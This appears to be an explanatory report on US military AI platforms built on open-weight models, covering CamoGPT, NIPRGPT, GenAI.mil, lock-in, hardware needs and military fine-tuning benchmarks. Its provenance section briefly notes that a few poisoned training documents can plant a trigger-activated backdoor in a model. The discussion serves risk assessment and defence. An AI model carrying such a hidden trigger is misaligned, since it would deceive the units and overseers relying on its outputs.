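# Model-agnostic military AI platforms built on open-weight models: design, lock-in and provenance

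## What is a model-agnostic military AI platform, and why build one on open weights?

A model-agnostic military AI platform is software that gives members of an armed force access to a language model and lets its operators replace that model without rebuilding the rest. A language model, such as those that power ChatGPT and Gemini, is a program that takes in text and produces text. Some military platforms run open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best-documented example is CamoGPT, a chat application that the US Army's AI Integration Center first deployed in spring 2024. An engineer on the team told Comanse, for *Army Intelligence* (2025), that the center hosts published models from Meta, Google and Mistral. The center trains no models of its own for CamoGPT.

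Suppose a staff officer has a long report on vehicle maintenance and needs to know which units are short of a certain part. The report is marked "controlled unclassified information" (CUI), which covers material that is not secret but that the government still restricts, such as personnel files and export-controlled technical data. A public chatbot could probably answer the question in seconds, but the text would sit on a company's servers, outside the government network. The officer instead uploads the file to an approved platform and asks there. The software finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from those passages. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

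In October 2024, the U.S. Marine Corps told its members in *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* that they could upload files to CamoGPT and NIPRGPT, a similar Air Force tool, and use retrieval in both. It suggested using CamoGPT to summarize reports and draft weekly situation reports. It also warned that both systems could produce entirely incorrect results and made users responsible for reviewing them. According to Semper Admin Portal's *MARADMIN 496/24*, the Corps replaced that message in 2026 with one on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon-wide site for commercial AI.

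### Networks, impact levels and authorization to operate

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) keeps its traffic on separate networks by sensitivity. According to the DoD's *DISN Connection Process Guide*, NIPRNet carries sensitive but unclassified traffic and SIPRNet carries secret traffic. Users call them NIPR and SIPR.

Cloud systems carry a second label, the impact level (IL). The Defense Information Systems Agency, which writes the security rules, lists four in DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025):

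- IL2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control.
- IL4 covers CUI.
- IL5 covers CUI that needs additional protection, and unclassified national security systems.
- IL6 covers classified information up to secret.

Officials also use the term "IL7", as in the War Department's May 2026 announcement of AI agreements for classified networks. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes it as the level for highly restricted data. DISA's overview does not list an IL7. *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026), from the security vendor Knox Systems, still counts four levels in the December 2025 edition of the Pentagon's main cloud security guide.

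For the officer's report, the relevant DISA rule requires the system's owner to prevent outside cloud developers from moving CUI to their own corporate networks or to any IL2 environment. Secret material has stricter rules. An IL6 cloud needs dedicated infrastructure in a facility cleared for classified work, and it must be a closed environment connected only to SIPRNet, according to the Pentagon requirements reproduced in Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

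An air gap is stricter still. AKIT's *air gap (2)*, an entry in an Estonian dictionary of security terms, quotes the US national security glossary, which defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand. Someone therefore has to carry a new model to an air-gapped machine on a disk. SIPRNet is separate from the internet, but it links many sites, so a server on it can still answer users far away, whereas a laptop in a vehicle may have no network at all.

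Even on a suitable cloud, an office needs permission to run an application. DISA first grants the cloud provider a provisional authorization at a given impact level. The office must then obtain an authorization to operate for the application itself, which requires a designated official to examine the security evidence and accept the remaining risks. The paperwork is heavy, and the Pentagon is piloting AI agents to write some of it, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report on remarks by the department's AI chief.

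### Weights, training and running a model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. They are stored as a file. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

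A developer trains a model by showing it billions or trillions of examples and adjusting its weights when it makes mistakes. This first stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model (the base model) on a smaller, specialized set of examples, such as Army manuals. It also changes the weights but costs far less. Running the model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them.

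So answering a question about the officer's maintenance report does not make the report part of the model. The report could become part of a model later if the platform's owner saves such material and trains on it. In August 2026 the company EdgeRunner AI and the Army's AI center announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model for Army users. According to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, some of its fine-tuning data came from CamoGPT.

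### Four degrees of access

What a buyer can do with a model depends on where it runs and how much of it the developer shares. The terms "open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe these differences. A closed model can run on the developer's servers or in a government cloud, and a developer that publishes a model's weights may or may not also publish its training data and code.

| Access | Inspect | Change | Copy | Keep |
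| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model as an outside service | Its answers | Instructions, and whatever settings the developer offers | Nothing of the model | Own data and past answers |
| Closed model in a government cloud | Its answers, and the data traffic around it as far as the contract allows | The same, plus the government's own controls around the model | Nothing of the model | Own data; the model only while the agreement lasts |
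| Open-weight model | Weights, architecture and the code that runs it | The weights themselves, by fine-tuning | The whole model, within the license | The file, indefinitely |
| Fully open model | All of that, plus training data and training code | All of that, plus the training recipe | The model, data and code, within their licenses | All the published files |

A buyer can see very little of how a closed model works. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may involve several models, with other software before and after them. The buyer can only test the system from outside. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists the options: checking responses to prompts, rerunning benchmarks, and "fingerprinting"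 the model's behavior to detect whether the provider has substituted another model.

A closed model can run in a government cloud. The version of ChatGPT described in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* runs in authorized government infrastructure, so a report like the officer's can stay inside the approved boundary. DISA also requires systems at every impact level to be able to encrypt stored data with keys that only the Pentagon controls. The Pentagon can therefore make the data unreadable without the provider's help, but the keys give it no control over the model.

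Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy models on the Pentagon's classified systems. After a dispute over how the military could use them, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and by May 2026 the department was working to a six-month deadline to remove its products, Federal News Network reported. Although the government, not the supplier, broke off the relationship, the episode shows that access to a closed model, even one already installed on classified systems, depends on both parties continuing to agree. A military that has a copy of an open-weight model keeps it even after a dispute with the developer. Zingg and colleagues make the same point, provided the user has enough computing power to run the model.

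"Open source" has more than one meaning here. CamoGPT's engineer used it for the models his team hosts, and many people in the field do the same. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classes Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's models as open-weight because their developers withhold the training data. It reserves "fully open source" for releases that include data and training code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. The Open Source Initiative's definition falls between the two, requiring detailed information about the data but not necessarily all of the data.

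Full openness gives a buyer much more to examine, but the buyer still has to trust the developer that the published weights came from the published data. Zingg and colleagues point out that running the same training code twice on the same data generally yields different weights, and that very few organizations could afford to repeat the training anyway.

### What makes a platform model-agnostic

Whether a platform is model-agnostic depends on the software around the model, not on whether the model is open. In an agnostic design, the officer's files, access rights, saved conversations and the retrieval software all sit outside the model. A gateway receives every request in one standard form and passes it to whichever model is in use. In principle, the operators can change models by connecting a new one to the gateway, without altering anything else.

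Ask Sage, a commercial platform, is marketed as model-agnostic. Its founder, the former Air Force software chief Nick Chaillan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that customers load their data once and can use it with multiple models, and that the platform can run anywhere "from a backpack to a cloud". The military has bought the platform, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) says it powers the Army's Enterprise LLM Workspace. In January 2026 the workspace offered more than 23 approved models, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026). US Cyber Command is building infrastructure that lets operators switch models as technology evolves, including to models from outside the United States, Axios reported in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

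None of this requires open weights. A gateway only has to send text to a model and get text back, and a closed model can do that as well as an open one. Nor do open weights make a system agnostic, since a team can build everything around a single downloaded model. All four combinations exist in US military use or development:

| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-agnostic | CamoGPT: one application hosting downloaded models from several developers | Ask Sage: one platform around several companies' commercial models |
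| Tied to one model or supplier | EdgeRunner-Camo: a single model fine-tuned for the Army | ChatGPT Mil: OpenAI's application running OpenAI's models |

The boundaries between these cells are not sharp. Commercial models are not always closed, and Ask Sage belongs in its cell because it works with models whose weights the customer never sees. EdgeRunner-Camo is a model, not a platform, and someone could already connect it to a model-agnostic gateway. But its Army-specific training is stored in the weights of that one model. The Army could reuse the training examples on a successor but would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

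GenAI.mil is harder to classify. It opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT Mil and Grok on August 31, 2026, and the Pentagon described the expansion as "eliminating vendor lock", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Yet each new assistant has its own working environment. MeriTalk lists files, projects and custom GPTs for ChatGPT, and workspaces, projects and reusable "playbooks" for Grok. A user who switches would apparently have to set these up again. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the benefit as the chance to get a second and third opinion. That benefit is real, but it comes from offering several products side by side and doesn't require any of them to have a replaceable model.

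### The reasons for open weights, and two worries

The oldest argument for open weights is that the data stays local. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a think-tank paper that predates GenAI.mil, says a key advantage of open models is that the Pentagon can run them on its own infrastructure, possibly without having to certify an outside developer. This argument is somewhat weaker now that closed models run at IL5 and can handle the officer's report there.

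Offline use is a stronger reason for building on open weights. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs connectivity and a lot of computing power, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). EdgeRunner AI built its Army model to run locally on air-gapped machines. The developer of a closed model could in principle license it for such machines too, but would have to put the weights on hardware it doesn't control.

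Another reason to build on open weights is adaptation. CamoGPT's engineer expected an Army-specific model to be much better at recognizing Army acronyms and giving advice based on doctrine. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* reports that officials working on the Army's next command system want developers and soldiers to be able to fine-tune models "at the edge", meaning close to the units that use them. Some closed suppliers offer fine-tuning as a service, but the customer cannot take the tuned model elsewhere. CSIS argues that with open weights, vendors could compete to retune and maintain a system.

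The last reason is that no supplier can withdraw the model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense (2026) that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and called the use of open-source models a new effort at the department. But the Pentagon signed up several suppliers at once, of both open and proprietary models, so it seems to treat open models as only one of several ways to avoid depending on a single supplier.

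A unit that has a copy of a model's weights can still find it hard to switch to another model. If it has fine-tuned the model, written instructions to suit it and bought hardware to match, staying may cost less than switching, even without a contract that requires it to stay. This dependence is called lock-in, and a unit can become locked in to the platform's vendor as easily as to the model.

The other worry is provenance, meaning who made the file, from what, and whether anyone has altered it since. Zingg and colleagues consider several possible attackers, including an outsider who redistributes a tampered copy, an insider at the developer, and the developer itself. A few poisoned documents in the training data are often enough to plant a backdoor, behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Closed models carry this risk too, and their buyers have fewer ways to check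 for it. But an office that downloads a model becomes responsible for checking it, and a correct summary of a maintenance report doesn't show how the model would behave when the trigger appears.

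## How does the US Army's CamoGPT work, and what became of it?

In August 2025, the team that built CamoGPT had three active-duty service members and five contractors, all at the Army's AI Integration Center, according to Comanse. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the team, said everyone contributed code. Eight people can build and run a chat application, but they could not have trained a competitive language model, which helps explain why they hosted published ones.

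### From prototype to 75,000 users

Comanse dates the start of CamoGPT's development to fall 2023 and its first deployment to spring 2024, while DefenseScoop reported that the center began prototyping in 2024. The two may be referring to different stages. By October 2024, CamoGPT was running on both of the Pentagon's main networks. The U.S. Marine Corps listed it at IL5 on NIPR and at IL6, the level for secret data, on SIPR.

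At that point users could upload PDF, Word and text files, sort their chats into folders and start from preset prompts for routine tasks. A later listing on Tradewinds, a Pentagon marketplace for AI products, also describes shared workspaces, where several people use the same prompts and files, and a way to ask questions about a spreadsheet. Users can also define tools for the model to call, or write programs that send requests to CamoGPT.

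The same listing rates CamoGPT at technology readiness level 4, on a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (systems proven in real operations). Level 4 normally means that the components have worked together in a laboratory. The listing describes the application as an experiment only and allows its use for research, experimentation and "related support activities". But in practice people used it for ordinary staff work. The Marine Corps had suggested using it to write awards.

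Army publications describe CamoGPT inconsistently. Pharathikoune (2025), in *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, calls it a machine learning platform that optimizes equipment maintenance, logistics and supply chains. This appears to be a mistake, since the team's engineer, the Marine Corps and Tradewinds all describe a general chat application. Such an application can answer questions about maintenance records if someone uploads them, but it has no features designed for maintenance work. Pharathikoune's advice that a subject matter expert should check every response is sound under either description.

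WIRED reported in early 2025 that CamoGPT ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, and that the team regarded the model as "expendable". The team must indeed have replaced an earlier model while the application was in use, because Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, more than half a year after CamoGPT was first deployed.

Published figures for CamoGPT's use include both total and daily users. TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches* put the total at about 10,000 in October 2024, and Comanse put it at 75,000 in August 2025, a more than sevenfold increase in ten months. WIRED reported about 4,000 users a day in early 2025, and DefenseScoop still put daily use in the "thousands" in January 2026, so daily use may have grown much less than the total.

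WIRED reported that in early 2025 the Army used CamoGPT to find diversity-related text in Army training material, a more contentious use than award writing. This required only the ability to upload documents and ask questions about them, not a special model.

In May 2025 the 41st Field Artillery Brigade, stationed in Germany, used CamoGPT on the secret network to draft plans for artillery and rocket strikes. *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo*, by Maxwell, Roger and Davis, describes the five-day test, which was part of a larger exercise. Planners supplied the expected enemy layout, a list of the most valuable targets, surveillance coverage, ammunition forecasts and the maneuver plan. CamoGPT produced several courses of action in under five minutes, with targets in order of priority, a firing sequence and resupply forecasts.

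The staff compared these with human-written plans. CamoGPT's drafts exposed gaps in surveillance coverage and flaws in the order of fires that a hurried staff might have missed. The drafts were weak on deception and on coordination with maneuvering troops, and the tool could not analyze terrain. Maxwell, who commands the brigade, and his co-authors are enthusiastic, but this is one unit's account of its own trial. It is decent evidence that CamoGPT can quickly produce a usable first draft, but much weaker evidence that the finished plans were better.

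### What happens to a question

Public descriptions of CamoGPT mostly cover what its users can see. The Air Force is stricter about its chatbot, NIPRGPT, whose architecture details are controlled information according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). The account below therefore describes how such platforms generally work, and the table shows which parts public sources document for CamoGPT.

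| Part | What it does | Status for CamoGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface | Lets users type, upload files and save chats | Documented |
| Gateway | Passes requests to a model in one standard form | General practice; the programming interface and the several hosted models suggest one |
| Document store | Holds files and finds relevant passages | Documented, for single files and collections |
| Tools | Run calculations or fetch data for the model | Documented |
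| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the text format the model expects | General practice; Llama chat models need one |
| Serving engine | Runs the model on the hardware | General practice |
| Filters | Check requests and answers | General practice |
| Logs | Record who asked what | Chat history documented; the rest is general practice |
| Test suite | Checks a new model before users get it | General practice |

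The staff officer with the maintenance report now asks which units are short of fuel pumps. The web interface sends the gateway the question, the officer's identity, a reference to the file and any preset instructions. The gateway checks that the officer may use the model, then puts the request into its standard form. This is usually a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the system, the user or the model, plus a few settings such as maximum answer length. Army researchers applied a similar principle to COA-GPT, a testbed for battle planning. Its "plug-and-play architecture" lets them swap components without rebuilding the system, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

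The document store then searches the report for passages relevant to the question. Suppose the report has 300 pages, or about 200,000 tokens, which is more than the roughly 128,000 that Llama 3.3 can accept at a time. When the officer uploaded the report, the store split it into perhaps 400 passages of 500 tokens each. A second, much smaller model, called an embedding model, turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. The embedding model now does the same with the question, and the store picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. If it passes on the closest eight, the language model receives only 4,000 tokens of the report.

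Retrieval works well when the answer is in one or two places. The officer's question is harder because it asks for a complete list. If the shortages appear in twenty passages and the store passes only eight to the model, the model will probably write a fluent answer that omits some units, and the officer will have no sign that anything is missing. The search for diversity-related text would have had the same problem if the Army relied on retrieval alone. A keyword search, by contrast, finds every occurrence of a given word.

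The store should retrieve only from files that the officer may open, but combining those files can still expose sensitive information. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a similar hypothetical case in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness data and deployment plans, all properly protected. Someone asks which units will have readiness problems in the next 60 days, and the system combines the sources into an assessment of weaknesses that no single document contained. The Air Force's FAQ warned NIPRGPT users about the same effect. File permissions alone can't prevent it, since the user may be entitled to see every file involved.

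If the shortages are also in a spreadsheet, a tool that queries it will do better than retrieval. Usually, the model writes a short query, ordinary software runs it over every row, and the model puts the result into words. CamoGPT's spreadsheet feature, which can summarize a file, calculate figures and draw charts, probably works in roughly this way.

The platform now has the question, the instructions and the passages as separate messages, but a language model can only continue a single run of text. The chat template joins the messages, with a marker before each one to show whose it is and another where it ends, in the exact format the developer used in training. With the wrong template, a model often still answers, but worse, and it may continue past its answer and write the user's next question.

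The serving engine, a program such as the open-source vLLM, keeps the model's weights in the memory of graphics processors, the chips that do the arithmetic. It first runs the whole input text through the model. Then, for each token of the answer, the processors have to read all the weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the calculation itself. So the engine handles many users together, reading the weights once to calculate the next token for all of them.

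Filters can check the input and output, for instance for Social Security numbers or for a classification marking too high for the network, and logs record the exchange. The Air Force logged and audited all interactions on NIPRGPT, and users had to consent to monitoring when they signed in. Such logs can also be official records. In Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that using an AI tool does not excuse anyone from their duties on public records requests and record keeping. He had just signed a policy covering AI tools and those duties.

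The test suite is a fixed set of questions with known good answers, which the team runs through the whole platform before putting a new model into service. It is not used when the platform answers the officer. A useful suite for this office would include the fuel pump question, with the full list of units as the correct answer.

### How much memory the model needs

Hardware limits which models a platform can offer and how many people can use them at once. A model's weights usually take up the most memory. Those of Llama 3.3 70B take up 140 gigabytes (GB) at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each. High-end graphics processors common in data centers have 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least two.

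Quantization reduces this by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Suppose the weights in one small group lie between −0.08 and 0.07. The software can round each weight to the nearest 0.01, which gives exactly 16 possible values, so a weight of 0.0337 becomes 0.03. It also stores the scale for each group, which adds a few percent to the memory needed. At 4 bits, the 70 billion weights take up about 35 GB and fit on one processor. The rounding errors make the model slightly less accurate, and how much depends on the method and the task, so a team should run its test suite on the quantized version rather than rely on scores for the original.

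The engine also needs memory for each conversation. To choose the next token, the model uses intermediate results from all the earlier ones, called keys and values. The engine saves these so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Meta's published configuration for Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer has 8 sets of keys and 8 sets of values, with 128 numbers in each set. At two bytes per number, one token needs

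2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 megabytes. The first 2 is for keys and values, the last for the two bytes.

The maintenance officer's conversation could realistically take up 8,000 tokens, with 4,000 for retrieved passages and the rest for instructions, earlier questions and the answer. That needs 2.6 GB of memory. Fifty users having such conversations at once need 131 GB, almost as much as the 16-bit weights.

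| | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 50 conversations of 8,000 tokens | 131 GB | 131 GB |
| Total | 271 GB | 166 GB |
| 80 GB processors, at least | 4 | 3 |

Quantizing the weights to a quarter of their size therefore cuts the total by only about two fifths. In practice, this may not reduce the number of processors needed, because engineers usually split a model evenly across two, four or eight of them. To get down to two, the team could also store the keys and values at 8 bits, which would bring the total to about 101 GB. For one person working offline, with 4-bit weights and a single conversation, the model needs about 38 GB, which a well-equipped laptop can hold.

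Llama 3.3's design also reduces the memory needed. In each layer, its 64 attention heads, the units that draw information from earlier tokens, share 8 sets of keys and values. If every head had its own set, the 50 conversations would need about a terabyte.

Capacity for 50 requests at once could be enough for thousands of daily users, because most of them are reading or typing at any given moment. If 4,000 people each ask ten questions in an eight-hour day and each answer takes 20 seconds, the engine is working on about 28 requests on average. Capacity for 50 would cover that with some room for busy hours, so in early 2025 a single server with four or eight processors could plausibly have carried CamoGPT's unclassified traffic. The secret network would have needed its own server.

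### NIPRGPT, the Army workspace and GenAI.mil

The platform most similar to CamoGPT was NIPRGPT, which the Air Force Research Laboratory released in June 2024. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon eventually used it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Its creator, Collen Roller, had expected little demand, and his team worried that people would ask how to make something destructive. But he said in a panel discussion that TechTarget covered that "people are just trying to get time back." The Air Force never disclosed NIPRGPT's models. They reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which are closed, so NIPRGPT, unlike CamoGPT, was probably not purely open-weight.

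On April 17, 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks, although the Air Force had authorized the system to operate. In the US military, the commander of one network does not have to accept a risk that another commander has accepted. Gabriel Chiulli, a technology chief at the Army's cloud agency, made the decision and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that soldiers were using experimental chatbots in ways that put Army data at risk. He also doubted that NIPRGPT would stay free. Garciga was concerned about personal information and sensitive contract data. The Air Force's FAQ, cleared for release that July, told users not to enter personal information and reported that a certified team of testers had attacked both the infrastructure and the models. Chiulli had little faith in such rules because he expected soldiers to use any helpful site they could reach.

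In May 2025 the Army launched CamoGPT's replacement, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which was built on Ask Sage and mixed closed models from OpenAI and Google with several open ones. The Army used the platform to draft its announcement, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), which lists a model called "LLM3A.3.3", presumably a garbled Llama 3.3. According to the announcement, the workspace updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, which would have taken a human reviewer 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years. That estimate assumes work around the clock; at 2,000 working hours a year, it would take 25 years. The Army gave no error rate for the updated descriptions.

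The workspace replaced CamoGPT as the Army's general chatbot. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop in January 2026 that CamoGPT had caught on only because the Army had no service-wide platform, and that it went back to being a research and development tool when the workspace appeared. Three months after the workspace launched, however, Comanse reported that Doyle and his colleagues were working to make CamoGPT a program of record, an established program with its own budget line.

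NIPRGPT fared worse. The Air Force had planned to retire it in 2026 but brought the date forward after the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* describes the memo that gave users three weeks' notice. Their chat histories and workspaces would disappear, their uploaded files would not move to GenAI.mil automatically, and the Air Force provided no export tool. *Air Force Replaces Legacy AI Tools With GenAI.mil* (Collins, 2026) confirms that the shutdown went ahead on December 31. Users who wanted to keep their work had to save it by hand. A replaceable model would not have helped them, because the Air Force was closing the whole platform.

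GenAI.mil launched with Gemini as its only assistant, which the War Department (2025) presented as the first of several AI products on the platform. Collins listed xAI's product as available in January 2026, and MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* described Grok as the platform's second model in February. But the Air Force Personnel Center dates the launch of both Grok and ChatGPT to August 31, so Collins and MeriTalk probably mistook an announcement for a launch. ChatGPT launched more than six months after it was announced. The Pentagon had also planned to include Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. A federal judge ruled the measures against the company illegal in late August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026), but Claude was not among the assistants added a few days later.

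GenAI.mil soon had far more users than its predecessors. It had one million by February 2026 and over 1.6 million by late June, according to the CDAO (2026), which was then moving its search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents onto the site. The department's AI chief put the total at 1.7 million around the start of July, Edwards reported, and the Pentagon gave about the same figure on August 31. In September, the site had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The timing suggests that ChatGPT and Grok attracted people who had not used Gemini. But the growth was also partly due to an order from Hegseth, who had told every member of the department to log in immediately.

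The Army still runs CamoGPT. It uses the platform to test AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and plans to move what works into its regular systems. CamoGPT also had a version on the secret network, which GenAI.mil could not replace while its assistants were cleared only for unclassified work. The Army has also continued to build its own chatbots. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (April 2026) described VictorBot, which draws on information from the conflicts in Ukraine and Iran to answer soldiers' questions, such as how to configure electronic warfare equipment for a mission. By November the Army also had Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that helps recruiters work out which waiver an applicant needs. MeriTalk reported that it took less than three months to develop.

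## How well do open-weight models do military work?

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, analysts at an Army research center tried a small open-weight model on documents from Project Convergence, a large Army experiment. The model, T0, had 3 billion weights and ran on classified networks. It summarized reports and identified their topics fairly well but struggled with text full of Army jargon. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes the center's next project, training open models on Army doctrine and measuring whether the training helped.

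### Training on doctrine

The center downloaded about 4,300 unclassified regulations, manuals and orders from the Army's publications website. They contain roughly 80 million tokens, while training even a small model from scratch takes trillions of tokens. Ruiz and Sell used these documents to make three generations of a model called TRACLM.

For the first version, Ruiz and Sell fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight model on nearly raw doctrine text, but it could not reliably follow instructions. They then took Meta's Llama 2 7B, removed tables of contents and similar filler from the text, and added 52,000 general questions and answers. That model still handled follow-up questions poorly. For TRACLM-v3, they switched to Mistral 7B and turned the doctrine into questions and answers. A larger open model, Mixtral, wrote a question and answer about each passage and graded its own work, with up to ten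 attempts for each type of question. This produced about 500,000 pairs, which they mixed with 300,000 general ones. The final training run took 26 hours on four data-center processors.

MilBench is a set of five tests built to measure progress. One has 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point courses and the Army's staff college. The other four have 10,000 items each, and the model must, for example, choose the missing word in a sentence or decide whether one sentence follows another.

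TRACLM's exam score rose from 31% in the first generation to 58% in the second and 70% in the third. But its score on MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, rose almost as much, from 24% (about what guessing would give) to 61%. Better base models and better training in following instructions probably account for much of the gain in the exam score. Comparing TRACLM-v3 with the chat model that Mistral made from the same base is more informative. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

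| Model | Army exam | Missing word | Next sentence | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRACLM-v3 | 69.9 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 61.3 | 50.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.8 | 66.2 | 75.1 | 52.0 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 75.1 | 59.5 | 66.6 | 36.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 70.3 | 76.6 | 57.9 | 68.1 | 71.6 |

TRACLM-v3 beat Mistral's version by 9 points on the exam and by 10 to 12 points on the two sentence tasks. It also did better on general knowledge, so the Army training does not seem to have damaged its general ability. Its scores on the sentence tasks are somewhat inflated, because the tasks derive from military text and TRACLM may have been trained on some of the same pages.

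The training also had side effects. TRACLM-v3's answers sometimes name OpenAI as its creator, because some of the general training pairs contained that claim. The model also makes up more information as a conversation approaches the 4,096-token limit. Ruiz and Sell suspect that it picked up the terse style of Army writing and tends to end its answers too early.

The Llama 3 row most weakens the case for fine-tuning. Meta's model had no special Army training and was only slightly larger than the fine-tuned model, yet it scored 3 points higher on the Army exam. The difference is about 17 questions and could be due to chance. Some of the exam questions also came from online study cards, which Llama 3 may have seen in training. Still, a newer general model had roughly caught up with a specialized one on the subject it was fine-tuned for.

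One of the paper's examples shows how hard such models are to check. Asked for the eight principles of sustainment (the Army's term for supply and support), TRACLM-v3 listed anticipation, awareness, responsiveness, simplicity, economy, survivability, continuity and improvisation. Ruiz and Sell credit it with perfect recall, but Army doctrine lists integration, not awareness. The rival model's answer was much worse, and TRACLM-v3 correctly explained in a follow-up that Class III supplies are fuel and Class V ammunition. Still, a list with seven of eight items right looks convincing, and two Army analysts apparently missed the error.

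### EdgeRunner 20B and GPT-5

FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues claimed in *EdgeRunner 20B* (October 2025) that a model small enough to run on a laptop had matched GPT-5, then one of the strongest closed models, on military tasks. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells the model. They started from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on 1.6 million questions and answers. Language models wrote these from military documents and websites. One model summarized each document, another used the summary and a section of the text to write questions and answers, and another accepted, repaired or discarded each pair.

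The company also made four test sets. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber set from scratch. AI helped write the other three, and Army officers checked them.

One question in the combat arms set asks how artillery units provide counterfire (fire against enemy artillery) when the enemy is jamming or intercepting signals. The reference answer lists preplanned fire missions, manual gunnery calculations, backup communications and passive sensors. The model under test writes a free-form answer without access to any documents. A "judge" model, which another company built from Llama 3.3 70B, compares the answer with the reference and marks it correct, partially correct or incorrect. Partially correct answers normally earn half a mark. An answer that mentions preplanned missions and passive sensors but leaves out manual gunnery would probably get half, and an answer that proposes something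 equally sensible that isn't on the list might too.

FitzGerald and colleagues report each model's error relative to that of GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, and publish no absolute scores. The reasoning setting controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. A figure of +32 means 32% more error, so if GPT-5 at medium lost 5% of the marks, the other model lost 6.6%. Each cell below gives EdgeRunner 20B's figure, then GPT-5's at the same reasoning setting, then the result of a significance test.

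| Test set (questions) | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combat arms (180) | −4 / +1, tie | −27 / 0, tie | −28 / +10, EdgeRunner better |
| Combat medic (446) | +22 / +33, tie | +32 / 0, tie | +52 / −10, GPT-5 better |
| Cyber (142) | +104 / +65, tie | +39 / 0, tie | +43 / +57, tie |
| General military (5,000) | +10 / +4, GPT-5 better | −5 / 0, EdgeRunner better | −6 / −1, EdgeRunner better |

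EdgeRunner 20B was significantly worse than GPT-5 in two of the twelve comparisons and significantly better in three. FitzGerald and colleagues count the seven ties as matching GPT-5. But a tie only means that the difference was not statistically significant, which can easily happen with 142 questions. At the medium reasoning level they recommend, EdgeRunner 20B made 32% more errors than GPT-5 on combat medicine and 39% more on cyber, and both results count as ties. The medical result is the most worrying, because EdgeRunner 20B did worse on that test the more it reasoned.

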